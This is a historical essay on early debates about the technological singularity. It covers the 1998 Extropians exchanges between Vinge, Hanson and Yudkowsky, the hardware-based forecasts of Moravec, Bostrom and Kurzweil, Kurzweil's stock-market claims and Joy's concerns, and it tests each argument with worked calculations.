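Most people Vinge talked to doubted that machines would ever match human intelligence. Max More, the co-founder of *Extropy*, was sure they would, but he didn't expect them to race ahead afterwards. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Scientists already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they haven't used it to make themselves smarter. Even a far cleverer machine would need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, all of which take time. Companies, for example, had used computers for decades before their productivity seemed to improve.

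In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He had previously called the world after superhuman intelligence unknowable. Hal Finney gave a good reason for the milder wording. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but avoiding large animals is enough for it to live among them. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman machines.

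This mostly satisfied Hanson, and he moved on to timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world sometime in the next billion years. He wanted to know why Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that.

Vinge argued by analogy. Evolution tests designs in the real world, one generation at a time, while people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Computers would eventually run such trials faster still, so progress should speed up again. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the brains or computers doing the thinking run faster, and he gave two counterexamples. Economic growth had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster, and it had barely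 changed over the previous century even as computers became vastly faster.

Finney replied that computers might still be too small a part of the world's thinking to make a difference. He suggested comparing the total power of all computers with that of all human brains. If computers had a thousandth of the power of human brains, and their power doubled every two years, they would catch up in 20 years and have a thousand times as much power as people 20 years after that. If their methods were as good as ours, they might then solve problems a thousand times as fast.

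Hanson granted all this for the sake of argument and found that the economy would still take about two years to double. That would be roughly seven times as fast as it was growing in 1998, but in the month or two Vinge had imagined, output would grow by only 3 to 6%. Finney also thought laboratories might produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that this had long been true, and that the rate at which people can absorb change had already been limiting growth.

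Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, thought comparing totals was misleading because most human brainpower goes into seeing, hearing, talking, dealing with office politics and throwing paper into the wastebasket. He suggested comparing the thought an Intel engineer can put into designing a chip with the power of the computers on that engineer's desk. On that measure, computers might already matter a great deal.

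Sullivan also argued that superhuman intelligence had existed for some time, in the form of companies. He had heard that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet organisations produced both. Language, money, writing and law let people form groups that can do what no individual can, and then break up and recombine. He thought linking brains directly might transform the lives of the people involved while an economist noticed "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP". His argument is a good reason not to assume that anything smarter than a person must change the world in a week. But a company is limited by how fast its employees think, and nobody can copy it overnight, so companies are weak evidence about machines that are free of both limits.

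### Vinge's odds

In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) repeated his two points. He then ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, while admitting that betting on them was "really foolish":

1. A very hard takeoff in a network made up of a great many small, cooperating parts.
2. No singularity, because programmers never learn to manage very complex software.
3. Computers that make their users superhumanly intelligent, tied with "Metaman", a gentle takeoff in which people and their technology gradually form a single larger being.

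Vinge gave no probabilities, so readers couldn't tell whether he thought the top outcome had a 60% chance or a 20% chance. The two outcomes he ranked highest were the most and least dramatic on the list, so he was very unsure about the speed of change and less committed to a sudden transformation than his essay suggested. He said a slow transition would be much safer and hoped for one.

Vinge had described the second outcome in his reply to More as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the regular doubling of computing power, which people on the list put at every eighteen months or two years. In the Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If a thousandfold increase in hardware makes software one step better, the next step takes another thousandfold increase. Vinge offered this as the explanation analysts might give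 in 2050 if machines had never become intelligent, without claiming it was true.

Vinge said he would bet on the singularity if programmers turned to unpredictable, biological methods for building large systems, and on the Counterpoint if they kept using conventional engineering. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and is hard to predict, so by this test the evidence since 1998 favours the singularity. As he had in 1993, Vinge also listed lasting technological unemployment as a sign. He expected the most effective research organisations to stop having shortages of scientists and engineers.

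Within an hour of forwarding Vinge's message to the list, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and conceded that his attempt at a focused discussion had been a mistake. He had assumed that Vinge's concept and analysis were specific enough to hold people's attention. He now thought Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but they weren't part of the concept, and he wasn't willing to defend them. Hanson thought the same of Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private opinions about its timing.

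Hanson was a little hard on Vinge, who had offered an argument and some signs to watch for. But Vinge's analogy between evolution and thought doesn't imply any particular speed, so Hanson was right that there was little to test. Yudkowsky had made much the same point five days earlier, when he wrote that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to check for flaws. He wanted people to debate specific designs for a thinking machine instead. When Hanson protested that he had asked about Vinge's singularity, Yudkowsky answered, "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity."

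### Big ideas and small ones

On 17 September Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend "explosive growth", by which he meant a sudden and very rapid expansion of the world economy. They had been arguing for a week about where progress in AI comes from. Yudkowsky saw that progress as a few breakthroughs in "a vast wasteland of useless failures", and expected a machine that improved itself to also advance through long stalls and sudden leaps.

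In *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) replied that if half a dozen big ideas explained most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood that page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He thought this was plainly false, so progress must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky's list of breakthroughs included Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, but Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big ideas and now had to collect small pieces of knowledge.

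John Clark, another member, asked why the number of insights should matter if machines could discover them at an astronomical rate. He argued that a fast enough thinker could make a billion small discoveries quickly. Hanson said he would need to hear why the rate should rise so much.

They also disagreed about the historical evidence. Yudkowsky pointed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe. Hanson answered that such breakthroughs had raised the rate of growth without a sudden jump in the level of what was growing. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. This pattern was consistent with faster growth in the future, but not with "AI gods in a few weeks."

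Hanson offered Yudkowsky a choice of comparisons, including the growth of cities, scientific progress and advances in computer hardware. Yudkowsky rejected them all, writing that reasoning by analogy was worthless, even when it supported him, and that he didn't "know or care" about economic growth. He expected a machine with a billion times a human's raw power, and said that only people with the right technical knowledge could follow his reasons.

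Hanson answered that he had the technical background and would like to see the reasons. He asked why, if so many experts agreed, he could find no coherent analysis in any publication with an editor. He also asked what a multiple of human power meant, since machines were already far faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income thinkers can earn.

His question was better than his answer, because income depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. In the growth model he announced twelve days later, competition halves the pay of machine workers every two years, although nothing in the model makes them less capable.

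### Recursive Moore's law

Hanson eventually found something he could test in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that Yudkowsky had written in 1996. It starts from a doubling of computer performance every two years, which would make computers equal to human brains around 2035. Computers then take over the work of designing faster computers. They need two years to double their speed, as human engineers did. The next doubling takes another two years of their own time, but they now think twice as fast, so only one year passes on the calendar. The one after that takes six months. The total is

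2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

and computing power becomes infinite around 2039. Solomonoff had reached infinity in 1985 with a growing number of machine researchers. Yudkowsky's machines get there by thinking faster.

The answer assumes that machines design faster in exact proportion to their computing speed and that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead takes d times as much thought as the last, it takes d/2 times as much calendar time as the last. As long as d is below 2, all the doublings together take 2 / (1 − d/2) years.

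| Thought needed for each doubling | Years for successive doublings | Infinite speed after |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Never |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Never |

If each doubling takes twice as much thought as the last, the machines only keep up the old pace. If it takes three times as much, progress slows even though the machines think faster and faster.

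Some of the work may also involve no thinking. Suppose making and testing chips takes three months of every doubling, however fast the designers think. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5 months, 8.25 months and so on, but never less than three. After four years the machines are partway through their fourth doubling, and their speed is still finite. They could still eventually speed up sixteenfold every year, so change can be very rapid without speed ever becoming infinite.

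In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called the passage the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky tied progress to all of humanity's thinking or only to the thinking that goes into computer design, and he thought history contradicted both versions. The human population had grown for a very long time while computer hardware didn't improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a proportional drop in hardware's doubling time. Hardware also didn't seem to improve faster in proportion to the number of people designing it, though Hanson had no figures and asked the list for some. He doubted that having twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time, or that hiring many of them in 1700 would have achieved much.

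These objections weaken the argument less than they seem to. If the number of researchers grows while the doubling time stays the same, each doubling must be taking more work. But the infinity disappears only if the work doubles with each doubling of performance, which would require the number of researchers to double every two years. If it doubled every ten years instead, each doubling of performance would take about 15% more work than the last, and Yudkowsky's series would add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. This assumes that one researcher thinking twice as fast gets as much done as two ordinary ones, which is probably too cautious, because two people also have to coordinate.

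Sullivan's objection was stronger. Yudkowsky had written that "constant, unenhanced minds" produced the existing rate of progress. Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, and he doubted that anyone could build current chips without the earlier ones. This feedback loop had been running for years and had produced ordinary exponential growth, with a steady doubling time. He saw no reason why the next step should be explosive, with ever shorter doubling times.

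The reply to Sullivan is that the engineers' brains may have been the slow part of the loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster or slower computers would change an eighteen-month doubling time only to seventeen or nineteen months. If that is right, the steady doublings of the past are weak evidence about what would happen once machines replaced the engineers.

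### What Yudkowsky thought he could build

Yudkowsky wrote within hours that he had meant the model as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that it did not describe a plausible future, saying that nothing justified extending the old doubling time forever or assuming that machines would have exactly the same abilities as people. He still considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made.

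The same is true of a savings account, whose growth is exponential but not explosive. Yudkowsky gave no figures to show that each gain would shorten the time to the next.

His reason instead was that he thought he himself could build a machine of superhuman scientific ability within five years, given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of "a Manhattan Project". He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. With less computing power, such as a substantial part of the internet of 1998, he thought it would probably take ten years. He concluded that humanity already had the resources it needed and had "passed the point of no return in 1996".

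Yudkowsky never got a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so this claim was never directly tested. He based it mainly on confidence in his own design, which nobody had built. He also had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", but he described this as a target, not a prediction. His own guess was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030. He later wrote that he considered everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete.

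Yudkowsky (1998) was more careful in *Singularity Analysis*, a long response to the comments. He called More's doubt about the jump from human-level to superhuman machines the best objection anyone had raised. In Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion, a program becomes more intelligent by rewriting itself to run more efficiently.

Yudkowsky expected a stall followed by a sudden leap past the human level. The first working program might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it then became as efficient as a brain, it could do the same thinking on 1% of its hardware, freeing the rest. This hundredfold gain equals about 10 to 13 years of Moore's law, and it could arrive all at once. A program that started out more efficient than a brain would not have this spare hardware and might stay at the human level for years, though he guessed ten at most.

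He admitted more than once that More could be right. He noted that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that any mind would meet an obstacle at that level. But he replied that people don't design their own brains, so human intelligence has never been able to improve itself directly and may not have run into any such obstacle.

By the end, Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the recursive model was not a realistic forecast. They still disagreed about whether an intelligent machine would improve itself in leaps or in small steps, and neither had measured how much harder each improvement gets. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) proposed that the next step in the debate was to describe the return on such improvements with formal curves.

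## Dates from computer hardware: Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil, 1988 to 2005

On the Extropians list, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about what would happen after machines matched people. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil tried to calculate when that would be, and they all used the same method. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, checked how many a computer could perform for a given price, and extended the trend in prices until the two figures met:

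year = starting year + doubling time × log2(brain / computer)

The logarithm counts how many more times computers must double in power to match the brain. A computer with a thousandth of the brain's power needs about ten more doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. Solomonoff did a similar calculation in 1985, but he guessed what a brain's worth of computing would cost. Moravec found a way to estimate it, and a 2020 report on "biological anchors" based a much more elaborate forecast on the same kind of estimate.

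### Moravec's retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of pictures. The machine was much too slow, and he concluded that AI researchers lacked computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his own forecast changed over the next 25 years:

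| When | Calculations per second in a brain | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
| *Mind Children* (1988) | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| *Robot* (1998) | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

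Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but his forecast date moved later mainly because he stopped expecting anyone to fund a giant project. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had still thought that engineers could make up a millionfold shortage of computing power in ten years.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's job would have to perform

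1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. He scaled by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But by his counts the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons would give 10^12. He could not test which method was right, or whether memory and reasoning need as much computing per cubic centimetre as vision does.

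Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it did the work of an ordinary computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the close match as support for his estimate. But he hadn't measured that fraction separately. If his estimate had been ten times higher, the fraction would have been a three-hundredth, which would have sounded about as plausible.

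By this estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power. Moravec doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were much cheaper. Bowden had said much the same on television in 1962. Moravec therefore based his forecast on when a brain's worth of computing would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

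A computer that could replace a worker would be worth buying before its price fell to $1,000. In Hanson's wage model, if computer prices halve every 18 months and interest is 5%, a computer has to earn about 51% of its purchase price each year to be worth buying. A machine that could replace a worker on $50,000 a year would be worth about $98,000, ignoring running costs. Computers would reach that price ten years before they reached $1,000.

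Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage from Moravec's *Robot* in which industries run by robots compete for matter, energy and space. In a completely free market, these industries would drive prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to South America after it joined North America, when mammals from the north wiped out almost all the southern marsupials. He thought governments could tax the robots and support people in great comfort, perhaps for a long time, but he expected robots to replace humanity in the end.

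In Hanson's account machines lower wages, and in Moravec's they also raise the price of everything a person needs to stay alive. But the marsupials in Moravec's analogy, like the horses that cars replaced, owned nothing, whereas a person who owned land would get richer as robots bid up its price.

### Bostrom's range

Moravec's paper appeared in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom told the Extropians about it that March in *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998). In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate and calculated an upper one by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17.

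The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was about six doublings away, so Bostrom expected a supercomputer to reach it between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether computers doubled in power every 12 or 18 months. He expected supercomputers to reach the upper estimate between 2015 and 2024. He added up to ten years for AI researchers to get access to such machines. Moravec had arrived at the 2020s from the same estimate because he was forecasting when a $1,000 computer would reach it.

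Bostrom acknowledged that the lower estimate might be too low for the first working artificial brain. It assumes that programmers can replace each group of about a thousand neurons with a much more efficient program, which they might not know how to do until they had already built such a brain.

Bostrom expected the software to come from copying the brain's methods of learning. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, so researchers would need those rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of input from cameras and microphones. Copying the structure would be hopeless if evolution had built an elaborate circuit for every mental skill, but experiments suggested that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is flexible. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became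 sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille.

These experiments are good evidence that general learning methods exist, but weak evidence of how soon anyone would discover them. Bostrom called his own estimate of fifteen years, or 2012, "a wild guess". He also doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, would work well for large ones. He was right to expect machines that learn, but too pessimistic about this existing method, which engineers now use to train the largest networks in the world.

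Bostrom thought superintelligence would follow soon after a machine reached the human level, even if nobody improved the software. Faster hardware would make the machine think twice as fast after 18 months and four times as fast after three years. Machines could also copy skills from one another, as Solomonoff had pointed out in 1985. This argument assumes that the computer industry keeps up its old pace, but it doesn't depend on a self-improving program, as Yudkowsky's does.

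Bostrom later added postscripts to his paper. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, more than Moravec's estimate and within the period Bostrom had predicted. He reported no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. A Swiss project had begun simulating brain cells in such detail that simulating a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, two hundred times Bostrom's upper estimate. In March 2008 he explained that he had only set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he considered less than 50% likely.

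### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil went further than Moravec or Bostrom, arguing that the doubling time itself was shrinking. In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he explained that he had begun studying trends to time his own products, because in his experience most inventors fail by releasing a working invention at the wrong time. By 1999, when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he was applying the same approach to the whole future of technology.

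Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution and technology speed up because each stage provides better tools for the next. He added that success attracts more money and people, which speeds up progress further. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that the computing power $1,000 could buy had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

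His mathematical model has two parts. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. That knowledge grows with the total amount of computing, which is V multiplied by spending, N:

V = c·W

dW/dt = b·N·V

Together these make the growth rate of V equal to b·c·N. If spending stays constant, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth.

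Kurzweil's model fits his own data badly. In the curve he drew through the 49 machines, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century. If the model were right, spending on computing would therefore have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, but the computer industry grew from almost nothing into one of the largest in the world. The likely explanation is that each improvement took much more effort than the last. More and Hanson had raised that kind of difficulty in 1998, but Kurzweil left it out of his equations.

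Kurzweil got his dates from the curve, which can still be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for one brain. On his curve, that much computing costs $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. By 2049, $1,000 buys the computing power of ten billion brains.

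Most people associate Kurzweil with two dates, 2029 for a machine that can do anything a person can and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives both, and Kurzweil made a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about the first. By the singularity Kurzweil meant a period of deep and rapid change, and he did not expect the infinite growth that Solomonoff's equation produces. His curve gives about 120 million brains' worth of computing for $1,000 in 2045, but the curve does nothing special that year, so the date depends on how much computing he thought such a change would take.

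### What a thousandfold error costs

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was easy to dispute. Roger Penrose, for example, suggested that tiny structures inside neurons perform quantum computing. Kurzweil thought there was no evidence for this, but replied that if it made each neuron a thousand times as complex, his predicted date would be only about nine years later.

His curve, which puts $1,000 worth of computing at 2.5 × 10^9 calculations a second in 2000, can be used to check this. A brain performing 2 × 10^16 calculations a second is 8 million times as powerful, so the computing power $1,000 buys must double 22.9 times to match it. At 18 months per doubling, that takes 34 years. Raising the estimate of the brain's power a thousandfold adds ten doublings, or 15 years. The next table gives the year when $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing, for four estimates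 of the brain's computing power and three rates of progress.

| Calculations per second in a brain | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 2016 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2023 | 2034 | 2045 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper estimate) | 2025 | 2037 | 2050 |
| 2 × 10^19 (detailed simulation) | 2032 | 2049 | 2065 |

Kurzweil's reply to Penrose was therefore correct only if computers kept improving at the rate he assumed. At that rate, neuroscientists could disagree enormously about the brain's computing power and still agree on the decade when computers would match it. With his estimate of the brain, replacing his curve with a doubling every two years delays the date by 22 years, much longer than a thousandfold error in that estimate would on his curve. At Solomonoff's pace of one doubling every four years, the same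 error would delay the date by 40 years.

The dates also depend on the budget, because a project that spends $1 million instead of $1,000 gains the same ten doublings. All these dates are for hardware alone.

### Would the software follow?

Moravec answered McCarthy that nobody had tested the old ideas on adequate machines. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI funding fell and researchers moved from multimillion-dollar machines to cheap ones, so the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about a million instructions a second, roughly that of an insect on Moravec's scale. It then rose to 500 million by 1998, and robots began driving long distances and programs recognising speech. Machines had improved steadily at chess, where companies had paid for the best hardware all along.

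This is a good explanation of why AI had disappointed people, but the chess example shows its limits. Chess programmers already had a method that turned extra speed into better play by examining more possible moves. In 1998 programmers had no comparable method for holding a conversation or running a company, so a faster computer would only have run an inadequate program faster. Neural networks later provided one for language, which supports Moravec's view that hardware had been holding the field back, but nobody could have used his calculation to predict when such a method would arrive.

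Moravec pointed out in 2004 that the new supercomputers weren't available for robotics, which weakens the objection that machines had reached his earlier estimates of the brain's computing power without becoming intelligent. Bostrom admitted in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the time needed for software was harder to analyse rigorously than hardware, but added that this was equally a problem for people who were confident that AI would fail.

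Kurzweil expected scientists to copy the design from the brain. Scanners were improving, and he predicted that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would map every connection from inside the brain. He also argued that the design must be fairly simple. The human genome contains about a billion bytes, and without its repetitions the part describing the brain would take about 100 million, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. He attributed the rest of an adult brain's complexity to experience.

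The size of a description, however, is a poor guide to how hard it is to understand. A genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain inside a living body, and working out the principles of thought from it could take much longer than writing a program of the same length. Kurzweil's evidence that software was improving was also limited to one skill, speech recognition. Between 1985 and 2000, the price of speech recognition programs fell from $5,000 to $50, while their vocabulary grew from 1,000 to 100,000 words. That is a 10,000-fold improvement in words per dollar, but hardware was also improving quickly during those years.

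### The points on the charts

Kurzweil supported his law with charts that started long before computers. He listed breakthroughs including the first cells, the burst of new animal forms in the Cambrian period, the first humans, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and argued that the gaps between them kept shrinking. One objection is that people know recent history in more detail. Someone who counts the Web as a breakthrough but treats several hundred thousand years of stone tools as one stage will find acceleration whatever the real pace was.

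Kurzweil also calculated that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, assuming the rate doubles every decade. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. The larger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress, so nobody can measure whether the rate has doubled.

A chart of life expectancy in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, shows how easily such data can mislead. The chart has six points, from 18 years for Cro-Magnons and 25 in ancient Egypt to 48 in 1900 and 78 in 2002. In a 2006 blog post, *What If--Just What If--the Singularity Really IS Near?*, an investor suggested that the curve might rise to infinity within about 50 years. A reader replied that most of the gain came from fewer deaths in infancy, which can't fall below zero, while the maximum human lifespan had changed much less.

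The computer chart is much stronger, because people can measure calculations per dollar. Moravec drew a similar chart and also found that progress had sped up. The choice of machines still affects how much the curve bends, and small differences in the bend become large when extrapolated over several decades.

The other common objection is that exponential growth always ends. A new technology typically follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil agreed that this applied to Moore's law, which he predicted would end no later than 2019. But he thought another technology, probably three-dimensional circuits, would then take over. Such a replacement had happened at least four times in the history of computing, including when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Moravec added that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers had published detailed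 reasons why chips were about to stop improving, but progress then sped up.

Four successful replacements of one computing technology by another are decent evidence that a fifth will come, but weaker evidence that it will come on time. If the new technology arrives ten years after the old one levels off, every later date moves by nearly ten years. On Kurzweil's curve, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would move the dates by about as much. Bostrom was more cautious and thought Moore's law had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, or beyond about 2012, but his own dates for reaching the upper estimate of the brain's computing power came after that.

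### The forty trillion dollars

Kurzweil opened his 2001 essay by promising readers $40 trillion if they understood it, a sum he meant for everyone together. Molloy (2001), in *Kurzweil Predicts*, posted his explanation to the Extropians list and commented that Kurzweil was "very bullish". Kurzweil reasoned that investors expected the economy to keep growing at its old pace, and that if they understood that growth would speed up, share prices should triple. Since the world's shares were worth about $20 trillion, their owners would gain $40 trillion.

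He didn't show how he got the factor of three. But for the 2005 book, when he put the market at $40 trillion and the gain at $80 trillion, the investor's blog gives his assumptions as 2% of extra growth for 20 years and a 6% discount rate, the annual return that investors require. The usual formula for the price of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the discount rate and g is the growth of dividends. If dividends grow by 3% a year, the price is D / 0.03, or about 33 times the dividend. If growth rises to 5%, the price is D / 0.01, or 100 times the dividend, which is exactly three times as much.

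No version of Kurzweil's argument leads naturally to a tripling. The calculation above requires the extra growth to last forever. If it lasts only 20 years, dividends end up 49% higher than otherwise, so the price can't rise by more than 49%. With the same starting figures, it rises by about 36%, a gain of $14 trillion instead of $80 trillion. But Kurzweil also wrote that the economy's growth rate would double about every decade. Growth of 3% would then be 12% after 20 years, and with a discount rate fixed at 6%, a share would be worth an infinite amount.

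The main mistake is holding the discount rate fixed. Investors who expect faster growth demand a higher return. Hanson had used this rule in 1998, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) describe it as central to modern macroeconomics. If each extra point of growth raises the required return by one point, then two extra points of growth raise the required return from 6% to 8%. The difference between the required return and the growth rate stays at 3 points, so share prices don't change. Prices fall by 40% if the required return rises twice as much as growth, and go up by 50% if it rises half as much.

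Kurzweil conceded in the 2005 book that a higher discount rate would cancel the gain. The investor saw no reason for the rate to rise, reasoning that investors demand high returns when profits are uncertain, and that faster growth would make profits more certain. But risk is only one reason for a high return, and Hanson's rule applies even without uncertainty.

Kurzweil's premise about investors was also weak. He criticised forecasters of the American pension system for thinking linearly because they assumed that the economy would grow by 3.5% a year for fifty years. Growth at a fixed percentage is already exponential, and at that rate the economy would become 5.6 times as large. Kurzweil and the forecasters actually disagreed about whether the growth rate would rise.

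A more interesting version of the argument, published in TCS Daily (2005), is that if investors keep underestimating growth, they will keep being pleasantly surprised, which might explain part of the extra return that shares have historically earned over safer investments. Even then, existing shareholders might not benefit from new technology, because new companies could take customers from the ones they own. Kurzweil denied that the 1990s boom had been a bubble and expected his ideas to lift the market over the next several years, but American share prices fell for most of the next two years.

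A discussion at Econlib (2005) suggested a test of accelerating growth. If output per person were more than five times as high by 2025, the national debts and pension costs that worried economists would look trivial. That would have taken growth of 8.4% a year. Total world output only doubled between 2000 and 2019.

### From a hotel bar to the executives

In the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist, both spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference run by George Gilder. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil joined them and continued an argument from that day's panel. Kurzweil thought people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle replied that robots couldn't be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, which Joy found alarming.

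In his April 2000 article in *Wired*, Joy accepted the hardware forecast. Until the previous year he had expected chips to stop improving at the old rate by about 2010, but advances in molecular electronics had changed his mind. He now expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030, which is 20 doublings in 30 years, or one every 18 months. He disagreed with Kurzweil that this was good news.

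Joy's main worry was that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines could copy themselves. A small group with the right knowledge might be able to build them without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. A passage in Kurzweil's book also disturbed him. It described a future in which machines did all the work and a small elite controlled them and no longer needed most people. Readers learned only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. Joy thought Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in the argument. When he asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's future, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

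Joy proposed giving up some lines of research. Kurzweil replied that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it, and that any country or company that stopped would commit economic suicide. He supported narrower limits, such as a ban on machines that can reproduce in the wild. He usually agreed with Joy that the technology was feasible. When a Nobel laureate said that self-copying machines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that a hundred years' worth of progress at the current rate would take only 25 years, because the rate was increasing.

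Business leaders later paid to learn Kurzweil's way of thinking. MIT Technology Review (2017) described a week at Singularity University, a company devoted to his theories. There, 90 executives from 26 countries took a course in "exponential leadership". At the listed price of $14,000 each, the class would have brought in $1.26 million.

Kurzweil also started a hedge fund. According to Fortune, its investors included the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Mike Brown, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Kurzweil thought software could learn to recognise patterns in the financial market. A fund that trades on such patterns can make money whether or not the whole market is worth three times its price.

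## Investors at the Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2011

Kurzweil promised shareholders that faster growth would make them rich, but at the Singularity Summits Peter Thiel asked what investors should buy if the future might bring either the greatest boom in history or the end of the world. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and ran Clarium Capital, a hedge fund that bet on large movements in the world economy. In 2007 he told investors to bet on the singularity, but by 2011 he was complaining that technology had stalled.

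### Who came

Dick Lepre, who wrote a blog about macroeconomics, described the first Summit, in 2006, on Daily Kos. He thought nanotechnology might make food, fuel and building materials so cheap that cost would no longer matter, which he called "China in a Box". He was stunned by how many of the speakers and listeners were afraid. He thought the reward justified trying, as long as the risk of disaster was minuscule. But the size of that risk was in dispute, and Bostrom gave a talk on it that day.

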